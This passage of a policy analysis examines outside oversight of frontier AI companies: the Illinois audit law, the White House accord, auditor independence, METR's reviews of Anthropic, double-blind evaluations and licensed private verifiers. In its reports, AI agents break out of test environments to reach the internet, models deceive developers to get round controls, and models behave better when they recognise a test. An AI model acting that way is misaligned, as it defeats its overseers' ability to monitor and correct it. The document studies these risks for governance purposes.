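The Oversight Board's members know the weaknesses of this oversight model from experience and have been fairly open about them. They also have a financial interest in its success, because they reportedly earn six-figure sums, their only funder may leave after 2028, and work for AI companies could bring in new money. In July 2026 the Board published a study of whether leading AI models restrict free expression. *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (Bell, 2026) described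 the study as part of an effort to extend the Board's influence beyond Meta. In October the Board addressed AI developers in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

Their advice on funding, terms and published decisions would suit an AI panel. The Board's methods are harder to transfer. It usually judges posts that anyone can read, and Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed. An AI panel would judge secret work, and a company can't easily undo the theft of a model or a break-in by one of its agents. International human rights law gives the Board a standard that Meta can't rewrite, but it doesn't cover how to isolate a test environment. The panel would need technical standards from elsewhere and members who could apply them within days. It would also have to withhold some details from its published decisions, because a full account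 of a security weakness could help an attacker.

An outside panel would also take longer than a committee of directors to learn how the company works, and few companies would want to give it binding power. Yoshino expects AI companies to create such bodies only after a crisis. A company that creates one could limit its binding power to a few decisions, such as whether engineers may use a new model before outsiders have finished testing it. The company should also need the panel's consent to change its safety framework. Otherwise it could obey every ruling on individual models and then rewrite the rules without asking, as Meta did in January 2025.

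## Auditors chosen by the companies: the Illinois law and the White House accord

AI companies may accept yearly audits by outsiders even if they would never let an outside panel block a model. In 2026 Illinois passed a law requiring the leading American developers to hire outside auditors from 2028, and in September six companies promised the White House that they would hire auditors voluntarily. Under both arrangements, the company chooses and pays the auditor.

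### What the Illinois law requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The state Senate had passed it by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's bill record, *IL SB0315*. California and New York have similar laws on frontier AI, but neither makes developers hire an auditor, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

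The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits only of large developers. These are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning, and that, together with their affiliates, earned over $500 million in revenue the year before. A well-funded laboratory with no product to sell yet would not have to be audited, however capable its models were.

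Each year the auditor must check whether the company has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks. That section requires the company to publish a framework, follow it, and explain any major change within 30 days. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. The company must also send state officials a summary of any assessment of those internal risks, normally every three months. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority.

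The audit therefore covers development practices that a test of the finished model would miss. But the company still writes the framework, as it does in California. The auditor must report if the company skipped a test it had promised to run, but has no clear duty to mention a test that any sensible engineer would run if the company never promised it. This is because the recommendations required by the law concern better ways of complying with the framework, not better commitments.

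Under the Illinois law, the auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company may not make the fee depend on the audit's result. The auditor's report must list the people who worked on it and disclose their conflicts of interest. The audit firm needs experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety, but it doesn't need a licence. The law doesn't expressly stop the firm from selling advice to a company it audits, or limit how many years it can keep the client.

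Auditors can see whatever is reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of the documents the company publishes. The company may make them read this material on its premises and forbid them to take notes.

The company must publish the report and a summary within 30 days of receiving the report. It may redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security or public safety, but it generally has to describe and justify what it removes. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also get a redacted copy, so the officials who enforce the law may not see everything the auditor wrote.

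A company that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes misleading statements about it faces a fine of up to $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations. Only the attorney general can sue. Even for a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum first fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. An unfavorable audit doesn't stop a company from training or using a model, although it would give the attorney general useful evidence.

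The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but this duty might not have covered the break-ins of 2026. It mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophes. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The duty also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls. An auditor could still have asked how OpenAI's staff handled the alarm in June, because a framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to incidents.

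### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

The accord has four commitments. Companies should monitor what their models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment, and make sure the models don't hack into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. An independent board committee should receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company acts on them.

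The accord is not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

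Trump also told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The remark was odd because the agreement asks outside auditors to examine how companies control their models. Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and its text mentions the possibility that governments will eventually turn the commitments into law.

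| | Illinois law | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Six signatories |
| Timing | Yearly audits from 2028 | Auditor hired by the end of 2026, with no date for finishing |
| What the auditor checks | Compliance with the rules on frameworks, plus internal controls | Whether internal controls work |
| Independence | No financial interest, and no fee tied to the result | Not defined |
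| Publication | Summary and redacted report | Not among the four commitments |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | None |

An auditor who took the accord's wording seriously could do more useful work than one who only compared the company's conduct with its own promises, because a company can comply perfectly with a weak framework. The first auditor would check whether the company's controls work, for example whether they stop an agent from reaching the internet.

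A developer can't satisfy the Illinois law by following the White House accord, because the accord doesn't require anything. The state will accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own rules only if that document requires audits at least about as strict as the state's.

### Deadlines for the end of the year

The accord originally had no deadlines. The six companies agreed to some on 3 December 2026, when they met the administration's AI task force. SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which it now owns. By 31 December, each company is supposed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to *Trump's AI task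 force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

The deadlines are voluntary, like the accord, and the auditors don't have to finish by a set date, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The task force has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

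The order of the dates is also a little strange. Companies could hire auditors a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against, and the companies will write those standards themselves. The board committee may not meet until January either, so managers could choose the auditor before the directors who are supposed to oversee the audit have discussed it.

The commitments don't name auditors, so a company could choose a nonprofit such as METR, a large accounting firm or a cybersecurity assessor. These would probably produce very different audits. METR's staff know how to investigate a misbehaving agent, while accountants have more practice at checking whether a large organisation follows its own procedures.

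On the day the companies signed the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in. According to Duball's summary, company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. A competent auditor with access to those emails could have found the problem, but her willingness to report it plainly would have depended partly on who had hired her.

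### Who pays the auditor

Suppose an auditor charges $2 million a year and finds in her first year that staff often ignore alarms. If she says so plainly, the company may replace her the next year, whereas calling it an area for improvement might keep her the client for ten years and earn her $20 million. Illinois law forbids the company to pay her more for a favourable report, but the company can still replace her after an unfavourable one.

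A company that chooses its own auditor can influence the audit without threatening anyone. It can ask several firms what they would examine and pick the one with the narrowest plan. Firms known for being difficult will then get less work, even if the auditors who remain all believe they are being honest.

Auditors have a reason to resist pressure from clients, since nobody will trust a firm that approves everything. That reason is stronger for a firm with hundreds of clients than for one with two. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a small specialist firm could lose half its income by offending one of them.

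### The experiment in Gujarat

Good evidence on this conflict comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India that required many polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The plants chose and paid the auditors themselves. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan report the results of a two-year test of a different arrangement, which they ran with the state's pollution regulator.

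The researchers randomly selected 233 of 473 plants for the new system and left the others under the old one. They assigned auditors to the selected plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff went back to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the dust and soot in their smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

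Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a pollution reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain the false readings.

More honest audits also led plants to cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The worst polluters made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties for them.

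The researchers changed several things together, so nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the repeat measurements or the better pay. But the results show that auditing can be almost useless when the client controls the auditor, and that the same auditors can do much better work under different rules.

AI developers are harder to audit than smokestacks because no instrument measures whether a company's safety controls are adequate. A second team can check a smokestack audit by measuring the smoke again and comparing the numbers. At an AI developer, a second team could still repeat some of the auditor's tests or reread some of the same records, which might be enough to discourage careless work.

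A larger difference is that Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could punish a plant, so an accurate reading had consequences. Under the accord, the auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board, and more honest findings might change little if the directors were willing to tolerate the problem.

Anthropic's June 2026 proposals for random assignment and industry-wide funding of evaluators resemble the Gujarat reforms. Illinois could adopt shared funding fairly easily, because it already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its law and could collect audit fees the same way. Random assignment would be harder at first, because there may be only a few qualified firms and some will already have advised the company they would have to audit.

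### Financial auditing after Enron

Financial auditing has the same problem, and the United States rewrote its rules after the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001. Enron had hidden debts and exaggerated its profits, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other services.

Those fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had much more to lose from a scandal than from losing one client. But Enron mattered far more to the Houston partners who ran the audit. Concern for the firm's reputation didn't prevent the failure, and the scandal destroyed Andersen.

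Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002, listed companies still pay their own auditors, but a committee of independent directors has to appoint and supervise them, so managers no longer choose who reviews their figures. The act bans auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The partner in charge must hand the client over after five years, and a firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that audit within the previous year.

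Congress also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors' work. Before Enron, accounting firms had largely reviewed one another. The new board could also fine firms and ban them from auditing listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the government's financial markets regulator, appoints the members, and a levy on listed companies provides most of the board's funding.

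It is hard to measure how much the act improved audits because so many rules changed at once. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compares foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some of whom worked in countries that kept American inspectors out. Auditors who were open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Both groups depended on their clients for fees, so the prospect of inspection seems to have made auditors more willing to report problems.

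But inspection hasn't made financial audits reliable. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits they reviewed. The rate across all audits is probably lower, because the inspectors deliberately look for risky ones. Still, accountants have had more than a century to develop their methods, so AI auditors are unlikely to do better in their first few years.

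The White House accord resembles the part of the Enron reforms that takes place inside a company. It has internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of independent directors. It lacks the public part, since no one inspects the auditors or punishes a company that misleads them. It also doesn't specify that the board committee, rather than management, should choose the auditor. The companies could agree to this with almost no added burden.

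### Voluntary audits as practice

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the accord encouraging but argues that it has a serious gap, because it doesn't define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One could even hire as its auditor the firm that designed its controls.

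Desai wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose commercial ties before they start, and have their work independently checked. She runs Schellman, which sells such assessments, and strict qualifications would help established firms like hers keep out new competitors. Still, the gap she points to is real, especially in the accord, which only uses the word "independent". Illinois at least has rules on financial interests and fees.

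Her point about skills is also convincing. People who test models understand how an agent might escape, and professional auditors know how to check governance and evidence, but neither group is qualified to assess everything. AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents, recently announced a service that combines a standard security audit with technical tests of AI agents, including new tests every quarter. This combination is closer to what a developer needs than either part alone, although it was not designed for the risks of training a frontier model.

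Supporters of the accord can reply that hardly anyone has audited a frontier developer, and people can learn how only by doing it. Firms hired in December 2026 would have a year of practice before the first Illinois audits. They would learn which records they need and which tests are worth running, and the companies would learn to keep better records. If legislators had insisted on a mature profession first, they might have waited a long time for one.

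This is a good reason to begin early, but not to let the companies set the terms. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few exist for frontier AI. Under the accord, the six companies will meet regularly to develop their own standards and best practices. The practices they and their chosen auditors get used to in 2027 could become the standard for legally required audits in 2028. The first auditors would set a better example if they published their findings and listed what the company had asked them to leave out.

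## What outside reviewers have been shown and what they found

METR, the nonprofit that sent two researchers into OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since October 2025. A year into that work, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

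The three METR researchers' best guess was that Anthropic was right. But they agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train good behaviour. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight claims to make its case on misalignment. The first is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Three concern whether the models have harmful tendencies, and two concern whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if they did. The rest cover the completeness of the analysis and the risk that someone deliberately builds in bad behaviour. If METR is right, the case depends mostly on what the models can't do, and that support weakens as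 models become more capable.

The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the published report would therefore have overestimated the monitoring, even though Anthropic was frank about other problems. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report's security content, notes that the company had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its automated filters for chemical and biological dangers.

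Anthropic had the right to redact any part of METR's review or veto its publication, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues report that they made only minor changes after hearing from the company and kept all their conclusions. This is reassuring about the review, but the arrangement itself is less reassuring because the public might never learn of a review that a company had vetoed.

### A missing answer counted as a "no"

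Anthropic had given METR more information in some earlier reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other internal material and interviews. For a March 2026 review of the model Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026), it showed METR five passages that were left out of the public report and answered more than two dozen questions.

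The clearest example of a reviewer catching a mistake came in May 2026, when METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" in an internal survey about the use of Opus 4.6. The survey was part of Anthropic's evidence that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development.

That was a small error, but METR had larger complaints about the survey. Too few people had taken part, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research, and so add to the danger, well before it could do all of the work.

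METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the company's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR published two versions of its review, one of the report as first received and one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. It recommended the first version to readers, so Anthropic's corrections couldn't hide the original problems.

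In both May and October, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but criticised the argument for it. The criticism is some evidence that METR wasn't just politely avoiding a confrontation, but a reviewer willing to criticise a survey might not be willing to announce that a model was dangerous. METR has not yet had to make that announcement about an Anthropic model.

### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

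Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to internal information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk from misaligned AI agents used within AI companies. METR noted in the report where a company had redacted something important to the conclusions. But the study covered only one month, and agents can change a lot between assessments.

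In September 2026 an open letter asked companies to embed independent evaluators on an ongoing basis. Amodei called for the same thing that month and committed Anthropic to it without waiting for its rivals. He wanted the evaluators to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Evaluators with this role could examine most of the development practices that pre-release tests would miss.

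Anthropic announced its first such arrangement, with METR, on 15 October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. This time Anthropic has no veto over the findings. It can require redactions only of sensitive information in predefined categories, but it decides what belongs in them.

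Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, Anthropic shows the material to evaluators, who publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they can. The company is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

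METR published its first results from this deeper access on 5 November. It studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which matters because AI that improves AI could leave people too little time to notice and fix problems. Most of the METR staff involved judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

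According to Brinsa, Anthropic said publicly in August that the speed-up was significant but less than a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

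The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. Nobody could have noticed this without reading both versions. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR was able to publish this disagreement, which is significant for a company that governs itself by thresholds.

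METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. The November team saw far more than the October reviewers, who had seen one document and published everything they wrote about it, but the November team had to ask readers to take much more on trust.

### The fourth break-in

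In August, before METR's staff had read anything, Anthropic employees assembling records to share with METR found a set that the company's July search of its test records had missed. That search, which found three break-ins, had relied on an AI agent because there were so many records and the company wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

Those records contained a fourth break-in, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million records. Anthropic scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

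A company preparing for an outside reviewer has to work out what records it holds and where they are. Even a reviewer who isn't brilliant can bring about this benefit by asking for the complete set. But reviewers have to rely heavily on the company's tools to search that many records. If METR's six embedded evaluators had tried to read the 9.2 million flagged records themselves, at one a minute, they would have needed almost 13 years of full-time work. Anthropic used its own model to judge its models' conduct, so a careful evaluator would want to reread a random sample of the records, much as technicians in Gujarat repeated some of the auditors' measurements.

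### Access to the model, information and time

The value of an outside evaluation depends on how much access evaluators have to the model, what they know about it, and how much time they have. At the lowest level of access, often called black-box access, they can only send the model questions and read its answers. With more access, they can also test it with its safeguards switched off or train it further. White-box access lets them examine the numbers inside the model that produce its answers.

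Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 questions about making a dangerous virus. The model refuses 90 of them and answers 5 of the other 10 correctly. She could report a score of 5%, but she wouldn't know how many of the refused questions the model could have answered. If the company gave her a version trained not to refuse, that version might answer 60 correctly. The 5% score would still be useful as a test of the safeguards, but it would badly understate what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model.

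Information can also change how an evaluator interprets a result. If she learned that the developer had trained the model on very similar questions, she would put less weight on a good score. Time affects how thoroughly she can test. An AI agent consists of a model and the software around it, known as a harness, which gives it tools and keeps track of its work. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes. An evaluator with three days may have to use the harness she already has, and so underestimate what the agent could do for someone with more time.

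METR's October review was limited mostly by information, since the reviewers had only Anthropic's account of its own tests. The investigators at OpenAI had only six days, so they were limited more by time.

### Four levels of assurance

Reviews based on such different access should not all carry the same weight. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes a scale for distinguishing them. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, used to work on policy at OpenAI and founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of AI companies. The paper defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous checking by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. The auditor verifies the developer's claims about safety and security and judges its systems and practices against relevant standards.

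The scale has four AI Assurance Levels. At Level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much of what the company tells them on trust. At Level 2, they see more non-public information and examine the whole organisation. At Level 3, they rely even less on the company's word. At Level 4, they check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. Governments might need that much certainty before relying on audits to enforce an international treaty.

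The levels measure how sure an auditor can be, so a company could fail even a very thorough audit. Brundage and his co-authors treat Level 1 as roughly the best of current practice and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. METR's October review fits at or below Level 1, since it covered one section of one document. The team now inside Anthropic seems closer to Level 2, although it has examined only some of the company's risks. Nobody is near Level 4, which would require a way to prove that a company had not hidden a model or records.

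A scale like this would help readers interpret the audits that companies have promised the White House, because "audit" could otherwise mean anything from a week of interviews to a year on site. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI systems, published minimum conditions for outside evaluations, covering independence, access and transparency. Anthropic now has its own criteria, including expertise in how tests go wrong and a rule that evaluators should not own shares in the company. But a company that writes the criteria for its evaluators can also relax them, so even a modest shared minimum is worth having.

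### A test that neither side could see

Some evaluators don't want to show a company their test questions, because the questions can end up in the model's training data, and a high score then means very little. In the past, an evaluator usually had to send the questions to the company's computers and trust the company not to keep them. The alternative was for the company to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, but few companies would agree to that because a thief could use the weights to run the model.

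*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test Google ran in August 2026 in which the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the evaluators' questions. Both sides put their material into an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator should not be able to read.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains how the two sides coordinated. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, supplied a program that each side used to submit its files and approve what would run. Before either side's secrets are unlocked, an enclave of this kind produces a cryptographic proof of what software it contains, so nobody can secretly add a program that copies the questions. The model then answered the questions inside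 the enclave, and Google saw neither the questions nor the answers.

AVERI tested the model first, with unreleased questions from MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then ran its own. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was a small one that Google had already released, so the pilot was a trial of the method and had little to do with frontier risks. The method would be most useful for tests whose questions are dangerous or secret, such as a government's questions about cyberattacks.

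The pilot could not show that the model tested in the enclave was the same one people were using outside it. An evaluator who can't see the weights can't tell whether a company has submitted a slightly safer version for the test. The company could deal with this by publishing a digital fingerprint of each model and proving that the model running on its public service has the same fingerprint. That would be harder for a model used only by the company's engineers, because outsiders would have nothing to compare it with.

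A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, and hiding the questions from its developer does not prevent this. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its own assessment and says its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Secret questions are also harder to check for mistakes. Google owned both the model and the cloud service that ran the test, so the evaluators' privacy depended on the enclave working as designed. This kind of test also could not have revealed that OpenAI's staff had seen an alarm in June and let the agents continue.

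### How much reviewers should publish

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that most of the claims are too vague to confirm or disprove, and that no company makes claims covering all the important questions about losing control of AI. She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about risk, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as they can.

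She argues that competitors would learn from this, because companies find it legally and socially difficult to share details in private. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from going fast, could also join the debate about standards. Her most persuasive argument is that if a reviewer publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether the reviewer did a good job or was too friendly. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in included an appendix on its methods, though not its prompts or code.

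The November assessment fell well short of that ideal. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason has some merit, because publishing details that speed up AI research would worsen the problem METR was studying. But the same details are commercially valuable, and Anthropic alone decides what counts as sensitive. A neutral expert with access to the full text could settle disputed redactions without making anything public.

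METR reduced the harm from the redactions by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see how much of the conclusion they have to take on trust. The evaluators also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both they and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to put it together. Outside experts might well have interpreted it differently, which makes the redactions more harmful than if the evidence were clear.

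### Too few reviewers, who know the staff too well

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company can't take away. The essay was published a month before METR's team embedded at Anthropic.

Outside reviewers are short of staff. Evaluating a complete agent is expensive, and six people can't follow everything that happens at a company where AI writes most of the code. But METR's staff have long regarded companies' reluctance to share access as a bigger obstacle than their own small numbers. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) supported outside assessments only "where appropriate", which in practice let its members decide when to have one. More money would produce more evaluators fairly quickly if they could count on getting access. Using several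 organisations would also help, as long as companies didn't give the most lenient ones the most work.

The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would normally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges suspects that METR would fail the accountants' standard. The field is small enough that banning all friendships would exclude many of the people who understand the work. METR could still keep staff off reviews of companies where they have close personal ties, and publish the rule it uses.

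Since Gyges's essay appeared, METR has told the public that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it seemed and that the company may have crossed one of its own thresholds. A company looking for a harmless reviewer would not have wanted those findings, so Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight. Friendship may still have softened the wording or steered the evaluators away from some questions, and readers can't check that when most of the evidence is missing.

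The objection that outside reviewers lack authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. A bank can't remove its examiners, because the law gives them the right to be there, and their agency can punish the bank for what they find. METR's team is at Anthropic by invitation, and nothing in the announced terms obliges the company to act on a finding. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims by 15 December 2026 to propose ways for governments to help fund such evaluators, secure their access and protect their independence. The comparison with bank examiners would be much closer if a law stopped companies from ending access when they disliked the results.

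## Licensed private verifiers: from regulatory markets to the FRONTIER Act

A law could require every leading developer to admit reviewers from outside private organisations that the government has judged qualified. Two of the main AI bills in Congress take roughly this approach. The idea goes back to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic.

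### Government sets the goal, companies hire the regulator

Hadfield and Clark wanted regulation to attract the money and talent that usually go to technology companies. In their "regulatory market", the government sets the outcomes companies must achieve and licenses private regulators to work out how. Every company must hire one of these regulators but can choose which.

Suppose a government allowed self-driving cars no more than one serious injury per ten million miles. One private regulator might make its clients run thousands of simulated crashes, while another might watch the cars on the road and restrict them in bad weather. Officials would count the injuries and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients exceeded the limit, without having to decide which method was better. A regulator that found a cheaper way to keep people equally safe would win clients.

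Hadfield and Clark distinguish regulatory markets from self-regulation because the government, not the industry, sets the required outcome. Regulatory markets also differ from the audits in Illinois, where the auditor mostly checks whether a company has kept its own promises, because a private regulator could tell the company that those promises were too weak.

The approach works best when officials can judge regulators by measured outcomes, which is hard to do when the outcome is a rare catastrophe. Suppose one regulator's clients have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a worse regulator's clients have a 2% chance. Over ten years, the better regulator has a 90% chance of no catastrophe and the worse one has an 82% chance, so officials would need some other way to tell them apart. Hadfield and Clark's later *Regulatory Markets* (2023) concedes that such markets won't work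 in all circumstances.

### Fathom's voluntary version

The model's main advocate today is Fathom, a nonprofit whose chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wrote with Hadfield that AI companies shouldn't grade their own work. Fathom is funded by philanthropists and takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers. It has no obvious commercial stake in the idea, though its reputation is tied to it. Fathom calls the private regulators independent verification organizations, or IVOs.

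Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, written during the 2025 debate over whether Congress should freeze state AI laws, described a voluntary system. A state would set safety goals and authorise independent verification organisations (IVOs) to develop the technical tests. A company that passed would get a certificate to show its customers, much like those Underwriters Laboratories issues for smoke alarms. States could recognise one another's certificates, as they do with driving licences.

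Fathom's proposal made hiring a regulator voluntary, whereas Hadfield and Clark's had required it. A state might therefore need to offer companies an incentive to join, and Fathom suggested protection from some lawsuits as one possibility.

California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 with Fathom's support, would have had the state authorise private bodies to certify AI models. Early versions would have given developers of certified models a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The bill stalled in the legislature and did not become law.

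A certificate gives a developer the same legal defence whether a strict or a lenient body issued it, so developers have an incentive to choose a lenient one. That incentive could have undermined the certificates. Injured people, who had no say in the choice, would find it harder to win compensation.

Virginia has since ordered a study, and Connecticut has created a voluntary pilot. Neither measure requires developers to hire a verifier, so neither tests the compulsory market that Hadfield and Clark proposed.

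### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would make verification compulsory for the biggest developers. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan led the bill, which was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts that the bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft the two had released about seven weeks earlier.

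The July bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of those below it:

| Developer | Size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report with each new model, and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, in the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, and hire a compliance auditor every year |
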